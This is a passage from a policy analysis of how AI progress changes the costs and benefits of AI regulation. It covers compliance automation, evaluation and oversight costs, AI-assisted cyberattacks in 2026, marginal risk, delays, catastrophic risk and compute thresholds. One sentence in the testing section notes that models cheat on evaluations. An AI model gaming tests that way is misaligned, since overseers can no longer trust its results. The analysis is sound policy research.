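An AI that could do compliance paperwork still couldn't guard a data centre or replace people where a rule or test requires them, such as when human testers talk to a model to find out how it misbehaves. It also couldn't shorten a waiting period. If a law made developers hold back the weights of their best models for six months, the wait would last six months no matter who did the paperwork.

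O'Keefe and Frazier expect compliance costs to fall in some cases if the amount of regulation stays the same, a claim they call "fairly modest". They also suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work.

Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, goes much further in *Toward Compliance Zero*. He predicts that AI will push compliance costs "so close to zero" that most regulations will impose no compliance burden. He argues that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, so AI will affect compliance staff in the same ways as lawyers, but sooner. He went through the EU AI Act and concluded that AI could do at least part of every task that critics call burdensome, from summarising the novel-length Act to describing training data and making training videos for staff.

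Ohm's prediction depends on which costs he counts. He includes paperwork and the judgement and coordination behind it, but leaves out changes to a company's products or behaviour. Even if all the work on data, documents and user information became free, 63% of the EU study's unit cost would remain, for human oversight and for making systems accurate and robust. Ohm also accepts that AI agents cost money to run, that vague rules are hard to automate, and that software can't replace a meeting the law requires people to hold, such as a board review. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than he does.

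Some sceptics think AI makes too many mistakes to do compliance work. Ohm answers that such mistakes would be a good reason to regulate AI more strictly. That may be true, but companies would then have to comply with the stricter rules by hand.

When compliance gets cheaper, companies may also have to do more of it. Ohm warns that lawmakers may write more complicated rules once companies can handle them easily. A duty can also grow without any new law, as one of his examples shows. German copyright law lets website owners opt out of some kinds of data collection in a "machine readable" way. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that an ordinary sentence in a site's terms of service could be enough, because language models can now read it. AI makes each check cheap, but under the court's reasoning data collectors must also check billions of pages that a simpler program could have ignored.

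### A system that inspects and repairs itself

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want to automate the part that Ohm leaves out. In the program they describe, an "Inspector" examines an AI system's data, code, documents and logs, and reports any breach of the law. A "Mechanic" then fixes the breach, for example by removing bad training data and retraining the model. The two steps repeat until the system passes inspection.

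This is a blueprint with acknowledged gaps. The Inspector would need complete and current information, including about data from outside suppliers, and nobody has a reliable way to verify such data without direct access to it. Some of the repair tools don't exist yet. The two components could also get stuck in a loop if the Inspector keeps rejecting the Mechanic's repairs. The worst error would be to pass a system that breaks the law, because the company would stop looking for the problem.

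Marino and Lane think companies will have to automate compliance because AI systems are becoming too large and change too often for people to assess by hand. Some systems already combine dozens of models, and a system may change before a human team finishes assessing it. If Marino and Lane are right, the cost of manual compliance is rising, and some of the savings from automation will come from avoiding an increase that the original estimate did not include.

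### What researchers have measured

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some of which broke the law. Three people with legal training and ten AI models then scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but seven extracts.

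The weakest model, o3 mini, was far too lenient. It scored 65 of the 120 extracts higher than the experts did and only two lower. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but its scores were less accurate overall. The experts also disagreed with each other, giving one document about credit scoring a 1 and two 5s, so some duties may have no agreed answer for a model to match.

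In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, published in November 2026, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act. Five were products or prototypes built for the purpose, and three were general systems. The best assistant answered about 90% of the questions fully correctly, and the worst answered 63%. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently beat the general ones. A company may therefore get most of the benefit from a general model it already pays for, which should keep prices down.

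Some of the failures were matters of taste, such as answering "not necessarily" where the examiners wanted a plain "no". Others could get a company into trouble. The top-ranked assistant said that a company that discovers a risk in its product has to correct it immediately only if the product breaks the rules, but the examiners' answer was that the company must both act and investigate. The test came from a regulatory affairs consultancy and covers the law as of May 2026, before the EU amended it. OpenAI has since released stronger models than the one tested.

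Neither paper timed a company's compliance work with and without AI, so neither shows how many hours AI saves. The closest evidence Ohm cites is a set of randomised experiments in which law students worked faster with AI and did better work on most tasks. For compliance itself, he cites reports that Meta plans to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. O'Keefe and Frazier note that many companies sell compliance software and that buyers should be sceptical of the sellers' claims. For monitoring, filing and staff training, the only evidence in either paper is sellers' claims, user surveys and reasoning about what AI can do.

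### The cost of checking

The top-ranked assistant in the November test took about six seconds per answer. At that speed, producing an answer costs almost nothing, and most of the remaining cost is checking it. If a filing depends on 20 answers, each has a 90% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is about one in eight. The company doesn't know which answers are wrong, so someone has to check them all.

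Under the invented screening rule, a report takes 40 hours and costs €2,000. Suppose AI drafts it for almost nothing and an employee spends ten hours checking it, at €500. That cuts the cost of preparing the report by 75%. Suppose also that an undetected mistake costs €50,000 in fines and repairs, and that 1% of reports written by people contain one, compared with 3% of those drafted by AI. The expected cost is then €2,500 by hand and €2,000 with AI, a saving of only 20%. If AI-drafted reports contained such mistakes half as often as human ones, the saving would be 70%. The saving therefore depends on how reliable AI is, which a time-and-wages calculation like the Standard Cost Model doesn't include.

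Regulators also have to check what companies submit. If a company can produce a 300-page file in an afternoon, the agency that receives it needs more staff or its own AI to read it. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend using AI, though they think some government tasks should stay with people.

### Why testing and oversight may cost more

Marino and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 that assessing one high-risk system takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. Those figures are for products like exam-grading software, and are a poor guide to the cost of finding out whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, developers still rely heavily on human experts for that work, whom small companies, unlike large ones, may be unable to afford. Their sample law would not apply until an automated test was available for no more than $10,000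 per model, but that number is a placeholder for lawmakers to change, and no such test exists at a known price.

Testing could cost more as models improve, because METR's time horizons depend on knowing how long a task takes a human expert. Suppose an evaluator chooses 100 tasks about as long as the best model can manage, and pays one expert €50 an hour to complete each task. Every extra hour of task length would then add €5,000 to the cost.

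| Length of each task | Cost of timing 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | €11,400 |
| 40 hours (best models, November 2026) | €200,000 |
| 400 hours (a year later, if the latest trend continues) | €2 million |

Evaluators can spread this cost by reusing tasks across models, at least until the models can do them all. They can also estimate the times instead of measuring them, but that makes the results less certain. Cheating by models adds work because someone has to read what the model did and decide whether a success counts.

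AI should make existing tests much cheaper to run, but it has been less help in inventing new ones, as METR found in November. As long as that remains true, running tests will keep getting cheaper, but people will still do the more expensive work of inventing them.

Security costs could rise or fall as AI improves. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, so its owner has reason to spend more on protecting it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the work of cybersecurity, which could lower costs, though attackers can use AI too. Guards, locks and special hardware will still cost money. The EU study allowed €5,000 per unit for security testing, which may be enough for a program that sorts job applications but is far too little for a model that a foreign government might want to steal.

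Human oversight gets more expensive when a system makes more decisions. An employee who spends two minutes on each decision can review 240 in an eight-hour day. If a better system makes 2,400 a day, the company needs ten reviewers to spend the same time on each. If the law allows, it could instead have a second AI system pick out the doubtful cases for a person to review. If it keeps one reviewer for all 2,400, that person has 12 seconds per decision and the rule probably prevents less harm, but an analyst who sees the unchanged staffing might conclude that oversight costs are stable.

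### What happened to earlier cost forecasts

People who expect compliance to get cheaper often point to environmental rules, because Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated total costs far more often than they underestimated them. But the evidence is weaker for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, which are a closer match for the hours per report in an AI assessment. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace safety agency, overestimates of unit costs were about as common as underestimates.

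In an earlier draft of the same study, Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or, when it gave a single figure, within 25% of that figure. They also found that some rules cost less than expected because companies didn't obey them. Noncompliance was the main reason spending on coke ovens fell far short of the forecast, for instance, and low spending of this kind isn't evidence that technology made compliance cheaper.

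Estimates of unit costs were consistently too high for one group of rules, those that use economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits. Under the American programme for sulphur dioxide, power companies could sell permits they didn't need, so every extra ton they removed was worth money. Scrubbers, the devices that clean smoke, removed about 95% of the sulphur, while analysts had expected 80–85%. Plants also found that they could burn far more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought. When officials estimated the cost of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, no factory could yet make one of the main substitutes commercially. Five years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning.

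Sometimes the expected technology never arrives. The workplace safety agency thought new smelting methods would reduce workers' exposure to lead, but the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt, and companies mostly gave their workers protective gear instead. Harrington and colleagues also ask why, if technology reliably makes rules cheaper, public construction projects so rarely cost less than planned.

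Later reviews are similarly mixed. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* made 34 comparisons between forecasts and results and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Companies complied with ten of the rules differently than the EPA had expected. The EPA had given too little thought to innovation for six rules and had got the baseline wrong for eight. It probably overestimated unit costs for four rules and underestimated them for at least two, and the reviewers could not identify a general direction of error.

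An EPA rule on renewable fuel shows the risk of counting savings from automated compliance before they occur. The agency expected fuel companies to meet the rule partly with ethanol from grasses and farm waste. Producers never made enough of it, so the companies had to use other biofuels, including imported sugarcane ethanol. The rule probably cost more than the agency had forecast.

### The Clean Power Plan

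O'Keefe and Frazier's example of technology making a rule cheaper to comply with is the Clean Power Plan, which the Obama administration introduced in 2015 to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. They write that compliance cost much less than expected, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. Renewable energy did become cheaper, and EDF, an environmental campaign group, pointed out that by 2018 government researchers expected onshore wind power in 2030 to cost 28% less than in the projections behind the plan.

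But the plan never took effect, so no company had to comply with it. Power companies cut their emissions by 38% anyway, exceeding the plan's 32% goal a decade early, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Power Plant CO2 Pollution Fell 38 Percent from 2005 to 2020*.

The main error was therefore in the baseline. Nationally, at least, emissions fell further without the rule than officials had aimed for with it. Enforcing the rule might have cost very little, but it would also have achieved very little. Similarly, if AI developers start testing their models thoroughly for commercial reasons, a law requiring those tests will cost them less and change their behavior less.

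### Does the same cause apply to AI?

Innovation lowered the cost of the sulphur dioxide programme under conditions that many AI rules don't share. The government limited emissions, which it could measure, and let companies choose how to meet the limit, so a company that found a cheaper method kept the savings. Many duties in the EU AI Act instead require particular documents and procedures, so a company that finds a better way to make its product safe may still have to do the same paperwork.

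The other difference is that sulphur dioxide was the same chemical in 2000 as in 1990, so engineers could spend ten years getting better at removing it. AI progress improves the tools for compliance but also changes the product they are used on. A test suite that worked well on last year's chatbot may miss the main risks of an agent that can spend money.

The comparison works best for paperwork. If the law requires the same report every year, AI can get better at writing it, much as engineers got better at building scrubbers. The comparison is weakest for tests of dangerous capabilities, because what those tests must measure keeps changing.

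*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas et al., 2023) recommends that when a government adopts a rule, it also decide how to measure the rule's actual costs. The EU still has time to do this for its rules on high-risk AI, which don't apply until December 2027. Officials could time the listed tasks at a sample of companies before then and repeat the measurements every year.

### Which duties will get cheaper?

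The table holds the text of the law fixed. Some test results support the claim that certain duties will become cheaper to comply with as AI improves. The claim that others will become more expensive rests mostly on reasoning about what the work involves.

| Duty | Likely cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents, user instructions, public reports | Cheaper | AI can draft them, though someone has to check them |
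| Following changes in the law, training staff | Cheaper | The work is done at a computer and needs little new research |
| Running standard tests, watching logs for incidents | Cheaper per test | AI can repeat them at low cost, but companies may need more of them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Dearer | Tests need human experts and longer tasks |
| Human review of individual decisions | Dearer | Systems make more decisions, and the law requires a person |
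| Physical security | Dearer | More valuable models need more protection, and software can't provide it |
| Cybersecurity | Unclear | AI helps both defenders and attackers |
| Independent assessment | Unclear | AI can score documents but may be too lenient |
| Repairing a system that fails a test | Unclear | For some faults, no repair method exists yet |

Most companies will have more than one kind of duty, so their total costs may fall and then rise. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends €60,000 a year on paperwork and €40,000 on testing, and that paperwork costs fall by 20% a year while testing costs rise by 10%. Its total annual costs would fall from €100,000 to about €83,000 after four years, then start to rise.

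| | Paperwork | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €60,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Year 5 | €24,600 | €58,600 | €83,100 |
| Year 10 | €8,100 | €94,300 | €102,400 |

An estimate that assumed costs stayed at €100,000 would be about 10% too high over the ten years, a small error by the standards of these assessments. The greater risk is that an official reviewing the rule after five years, when costs would be 17% lower than at the start, might project a further fall just as costs were about to rise.

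## What happens to the harms a rule prevents and the benefits it delays?

In the financial adviser example, harm grew by 25% every year, but real harm need not grow in step with capability.

### Three shapes of the harm curve

Sometimes harm grows smoothly. If each year's AI models write slightly more convincing scam emails, slightly more people fall for them. An analyst who extends that trend by a year or two probably won't be far wrong.

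Harm can also jump when AI first becomes able to do a whole task, even if it improves gradually at each step. Suppose breaking into a company's network requires getting ten steps right in a row. If an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of breaking in is p¹⁰. At 50% a step, it gets in about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% it gets in about once in nine, and at 95% about three times in five.

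Harm can also fall as AI improves, because defenders use it too. Suppose an old program has 100 serious flaws, and each year its maker finds and fixes a tenth of those that remain. After three years, about 73 are left. If better AI lets the maker find and fix half of them each year instead, 12 or 13 are left. But attackers can use the same AI to search for flaws, so harm may rise before it falls. New code also brings new flaws.

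### Cyber security in 2026

From January to mid-November 2026, the bodies that catalogue software flaws recorded more than 100,000 new ones, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, took these figures from the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% this year.

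The share of recorded flaws that are exploited used to be higher. According to VulnCheck, it peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026) and was 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, recorded flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. Anyone who assumed that harm grows as fast as the number of known flaws would have overestimated the harm.

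Harm can still grow when attackers exploit a steady share of flaws. If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers continue to exploit 1.4% of them, they exploit twice as many. They may also take months or years to use a flaw, so the number of recent flaws exploited will keep growing.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) points out that some bugs are easier to exploit than others, and that attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. Counts of exploited flaws also disagree. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported that Google's researchers found 18 a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. VulnCheck counted 495 in six months, or about 82 a month. Google's count is less than a quarter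 of VulnCheck's but grew much faster.

Garrity concluded from the first half of the year that AI's impact had been "real but modest". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November British officials were warning of more attacks but had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as known flaws. Three weeks later, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

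The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences, and running it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search faster and more thoroughly than a person and cost little to run. But they are easy to detect, and basic security practice would have stopped nearly every attack the agency had seen.

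Japan's figures look more like a jump. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day, from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The rate was still only about ten a day in September, based on the monthly total in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

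One attack can lead to many reports, though. In November an attack on Plaid, a Japanese service provider, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. Nippon.com says attackers probably used AI in many of the October cases but gives no count.

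### Capability, price and adoption

The rise in attacks does not reveal how much of it came from better AI. The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

Successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × share that succeed

An eightfold rise could mean that all three doubled, or that eight times as many people attacked with the same tools and success rate. Cheaper AI mostly increases the number of attackers and attempts, while more capable AI mostly increases the share that succeed. Capability, price and adoption all changed in 2026, and neither the British nor the Japanese figures separate their effects.

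A fall in price alone can cause a jump in harm. If an attempted break-in costs €10 and brings in €8 on average, it isn't worth making. Once the cost drops to €5, a criminal can profit from every target of that kind, even if AI has not become more capable.

The NCSC's findings suggest that price and adoption mattered most. An analyst in 2025 who assumed that attackers' best tools would get cheaper and spread but not improve might have forecast much of the rise. But cheap open models are themselves a result of AI progress, so the analyst would have needed a view about progress to forecast the price. The cause of the rise also affects the later years of a forecast, because growth from adoption slows once most criminals use the tools, while growth from capability may not.

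For a cost-benefit analysis, the finding that basic security still works matters at least as much as the rise. A rule that requires companies to install updates and protect their passwords would prevent about the same share of a larger harm, as in Case A of the financial adviser example.

Some security rules may become less effective even if their wording stays the same. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that took 100 days to fix every flaw would have fixed at least half of them before the first known attack in 2025, but at most half in 2026. A rule that gave companies 100 days would therefore have averted a smaller share of the harm in 2026, as in Case B.

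A larger change may be coming. Two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) announced the result on 1 December. Solving a test does no harm, and attackers may not have these models yet. But the autumn attacks relied on old weaknesses, so they are poor evidence of what will happen once criminals can do this too.

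### Harm compared with what?

People who misuse an AI model might have done the same damage with another tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), proposed a test of "marginal risk", the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, such as a search engine. They applied the test to open models, which anyone can download, and also considered how well existing defences would cope.

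They found too little research to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. For hacking, they found no evidence that attackers had used open models to automate the search for security flaws. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, where they thought open models already added considerable risk. A few months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used much the same test and advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

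The test prevents the common mistake of blaming AI for everything people do with it, but its answer soon goes out of date. By November 2026 the NCSC was reporting that attackers used cheap open models, so the finding on hacking is a poor guide to the present.

The answer also depends on which year's tools an analyst uses for comparison. Suppose criminals could commit 100 successful frauds a year before any of these models existed, and each year's new model allows ten more than the last.

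| Year | Frauds possible with the new model | With the best earlier tool | Added, compared with the earlier tool | Added, compared with the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 | 140 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 100 |

If each of ten models adds only ten frauds to what was already possible, a government that judges each model separately might approve them all, even though together they double the number of frauds from 100 to 200.

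If the government is deciding whether to block one company's model in year ten, the right figure for the risk is 10, because criminals could still use last year's model. It is 100 for a law that would have covered every model since year one, because last year's model would not have been available either. An assessment of such a law that measured a marginal risk of 10 in the first year and held it fixed would understate the risk in year ten by a factor of ten.

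Few laws reach every developer. If a British law restrains British companies but criminals can download a similar foreign model nine months later, the law prevents only nine months of extra fraud. That may still be worthwhile, especially if banks use the time to improve their checks.

### What a delay costs

Opponents of broad AI regulation often base their case on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing something else. They count the short-run cost of administering a rule and the output lost to it. Over the long run, their greater worry is about products that never appear, such as a drug that researchers would have found with an AI system that nobody built. They compare AI to electricity because many industries can build on it, and argue that a rule discouraging experiments with AI will hold back all of them.

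Critics who worry about delayed benefits object most to laws that make developers prove a product safe in advance. If a company needs approval each time it alters a model or uses it for something new, the approvals can cost more than the improvement is worth. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily than start-ups, so the rule may also protect large companies from competition. These critics don't necessarily oppose all regulation. Some want governments to start with existing laws and to let companies try new uses under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules.

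This argument points to a real gap in official assessments such as the British one, which put no price on customers' losses. But its supporters rarely estimate those losses for a particular rule. They cite forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other banks that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years. Those forecasts cover AI as a whole, and a rule on exam-grading software puts very little of that gain at risk. Future harms are also hard to list in advance, so an analysis that counts benefits from products nobody has thought of yet must also allow for harms nobody has foreseen.

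Economists can estimate the cost of a delay once it is over. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Jerry Hausman (1997) estimated that regulatory delays to mobile phones had cost American consumers tens of billions of dollars. By then he could see how many people bought phones and at what prices. Officials assessing an AI rule have no such data for a product that is not yet on sale.

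Cost-benefit analyses can at least get the effect of capability growth right. Suppose an AI system that helps doctors read scans is worth €100 million a year to patients, and a rule delays its launch by six months. The delay costs €50 million. If capability growth doubles the system's value, the same delay costs €100 million.

If a rule instead delays every new version by six months, patients lose the first six months of benefits and then always use a version six months older than the best one. If the system never improves, the older version is just as good, so the loss stops after the first six months. If the system's value grows by 25% a year, the older version is worth about 11% less than the best one (1 − 1.25^(−0.5) ≈ 0.106).

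| Value lost after launch, € million | No improvement | Value grows by 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 26 |
| Year 10 | 0 | 79 |
| Total, years 2 to 10 | 0 | 340 |

A fixed-capability analysis would therefore value the first delay correctly but omit all €340 million, before discounting. These figures assume that hospitals would otherwise install each version immediately. If a hospital needs a year to prepare for an upgrade and can prepare during the regulator's review, a six-month review doesn't delay the benefits to patients.

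A rule can also increase the use of AI by making buyers trust the products. This was the only benefit to which British officials gave a monetary value. Suppose the scan reader would reach 20% of hospitals without a safety certificate and 25% with one. If each hospital gets the same value from it, the certificate adds €25 million a year and makes up for the original six-month delay after two years. The gain will be smaller if doctors would soon have learned to trust the system by using it, and there may be no gain if the certificate tests for the wrong problems.

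### Rare, very large harms

Most official assessments leave out disasters that have never happened, because officials have no past cases to count and experts disagree about the probability. The losses may also be hard to express in money. But leaving a disaster out of the total has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

If an AI failure would cost the British financial system £10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is £100 million a year. But nine times out of ten, a decade will pass without the failure, and an official who relies on that decade's record will find no loss.

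Holding capability fixed adds a second error. If the annual chance of a £10 billion loss stays at 1%, the expected loss over ten years is £1 billion before discounting. If the chance grows by a fifth each year as banks hand more decisions to AI, it passes 5% in year ten and the expected loss over the decade is £2.6 billion. Better monitoring could make the chance fall instead.

A small change in a risk like this can decide whether a rule is worthwhile. The British government's preferred policy needed to prevent a little over £40 million of extra harm a year to break even, and it would roughly do so by cutting the yearly chance of the failure from 1% to 0.6%.

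For larger disasters, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If officials value each life at £2 million, a disaster that kills a million people costs £2 trillion. A rule that reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by one in a million is worth £2 million a year, while a reduction of one in 10,000 is worth £200 million a year. The first figure is far too small to justify the British policy and the second is several times the policy's cost, but nobody can tell from past disasters which is closer.

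Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that current AI rules deal with separate problems such as privacy and consumer safety, but leave out the risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone prevention for lack of scientific certainty if waiting could cause irreversible harm. In their view, international law already obliges states to reduce the extinction risk from AI.

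The principle is a good answer to officials who treat an unknown probability as zero. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, or which of two rules to adopt, because either rule could reduce the risk by an unknown amount. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a new drug arrives.

The omission can make a rule look better or worse, depending on what the rule does. An assessment will undervalue a law that makes developers secure their most dangerous models if it leaves out the disasters the law might prevent. If it leaves out the pandemic that a faster vaccine might have stopped, a law that slows vaccine research will look less costly than it is. Neither omission is likely to matter for a rule on CV-screening software.

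## Do safety frameworks and compute thresholds allow for capability growth?

A law aimed at the most capable AI models has to define which models those are. Legislators have usually chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The largest AI developers have safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

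Safety frameworks and compute thresholds can both go out of date as AI improves. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of capability. A framework protects people less if the company relies on tests of what its model could do months ago. An analyst who assumes that either one will avert the same share of harm for ten years is holding capability fixed, even if every other term in the calculation grows.

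### What the two thresholds cover

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) to train it. They can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on tests or a decision by the European Commission. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presume" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff regulators have.

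California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, used the same figure. California counts the compute used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

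Computation has practical advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested. The largest training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of money, so a high threshold spares small companies. And for several years, as Caputo notes, more pretraining led fairly predictably to better models.

### How a fixed number drifts

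Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14) between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the Californian threshold, would take 10²⁵, the European threshold, in about 27 months. The range of estimates gives 17 months to almost four years.

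METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. If algorithmic progress sped up by as much everywhere, the 27 months would shrink to about 13. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, so a small developer may have to wait longer than the average.

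Epoch AI has also estimated that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. The table combines this with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, a round number close to the eight-month estimate. It assumes that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million when the law takes effect.

| Years after the law | Operations needed for the original capability | Cost of training that capability | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations |
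|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $26 million | $77 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $6.6 million | $59 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | $46 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | $110,000 | $27 million |

After five years, a developer could reproduce the original capability with 1/243 of the computation, for about the price of a sports car, and the model would be far below both thresholds. Over the same period, the cost of a training run at California's threshold would fall by almost three-quarters, so more companies could afford one and would have to comply.

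The threshold still catches the most capable models, which is enough if the aim is to keep track of them, but it also catches a growing number of ordinary ones. GPT-4 was among the first models above 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. The threshold is a problem if the aim is to control a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, because each year the law misses more of the models that have it.

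In a cost-benefit analysis, the first kind of drift raises compliance costs and the second lowers the share of harm averted. For example, the estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the American reporting rule would have doubled if cheaper computing had brought 30 companies under the rule instead of 15.

### Computation that the threshold misses

Caputo was writing in early 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs and had turned to "reasoning" models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation per question. A company can let a model use 100 times as many operations on a problem without adding to the model's total training compute.

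Compute thresholds cover the training of such models better than their use. California's total includes reinforcement learning, and a recital of the EU Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data before release. Neither total includes the computation that customers use after release, so two models with the same training total may have very different abilities, depending on how long their users let them run.

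Caputo also expected the number of companies producing leading models to grow, so that regulators would no longer have a short list to watch. That part of his argument has held up less well so far, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still lead. While the list stays short, regulators can correct some of a threshold's errors by naming models individually, if they have the legal authority.

Casper and colleagues defend compute and cost thresholds as part of their case for rules that produce evidence. A rough threshold does less damage in such rules than in a law that requires a licence before release. If California's SB 53 wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some extra information, whereas the same mistake in a licensing law could keep a useful product off the market for months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering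 evidence for later policies, and reports that it has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. But a disclosure law can't produce evidence about models it doesn't cover, so drift also affects what legislators will know when they revise the law.

### Thresholds based on the company

An entity-based threshold applies to a company instead of a model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting a company's yearly spending on AI research as one possible test. They argued that many risks come from how a developer behaves as a whole, including how it guards its models and what it does with them before release. With this kind of threshold, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether each new model counts, and the company stays covered when its training methods improve.

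The main drawback is that the law does not cover small companies with dangerous models. In the table above, the original capability costs $110,000 to train after five years, so a small company could train it and stay far below a $1 billion spending threshold. Entity-based thresholds work best if the worst risks come from the newest models and those models stay expensive to train.

A fixed revenue threshold can also cover more companies as they grow. SB 53's entity-based test counts developers as large if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year. A company with $200 million in revenue would pass that in under three years if it grew by 40% a year, but would take almost ten years at 10%. These rates are the upper and lower ends of the UK government's growth forecast for the country's AI industry. The test can also miss a rich company that sells nothing. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up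 co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars but had no product.

Most of California's duties apply only if a developer meets both the computation and revenue tests. This protects small companies, but it also leaves out a large company's efficient model if training took too little computation, and a start-up's expensive model if the start-up has too little revenue. Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue test from $100 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. An analyst who takes the law as written should let its coverage change over the time horizon, because officials can't simply adjust the thresholds to keep it constant.

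### Why a test result goes out of date

A regulator or developer can test what a model does instead of counting operations. This avoids the problem with algorithms, but a test result describes the model only as the testers used it. Six months later, users may be getting much more out of the same model.

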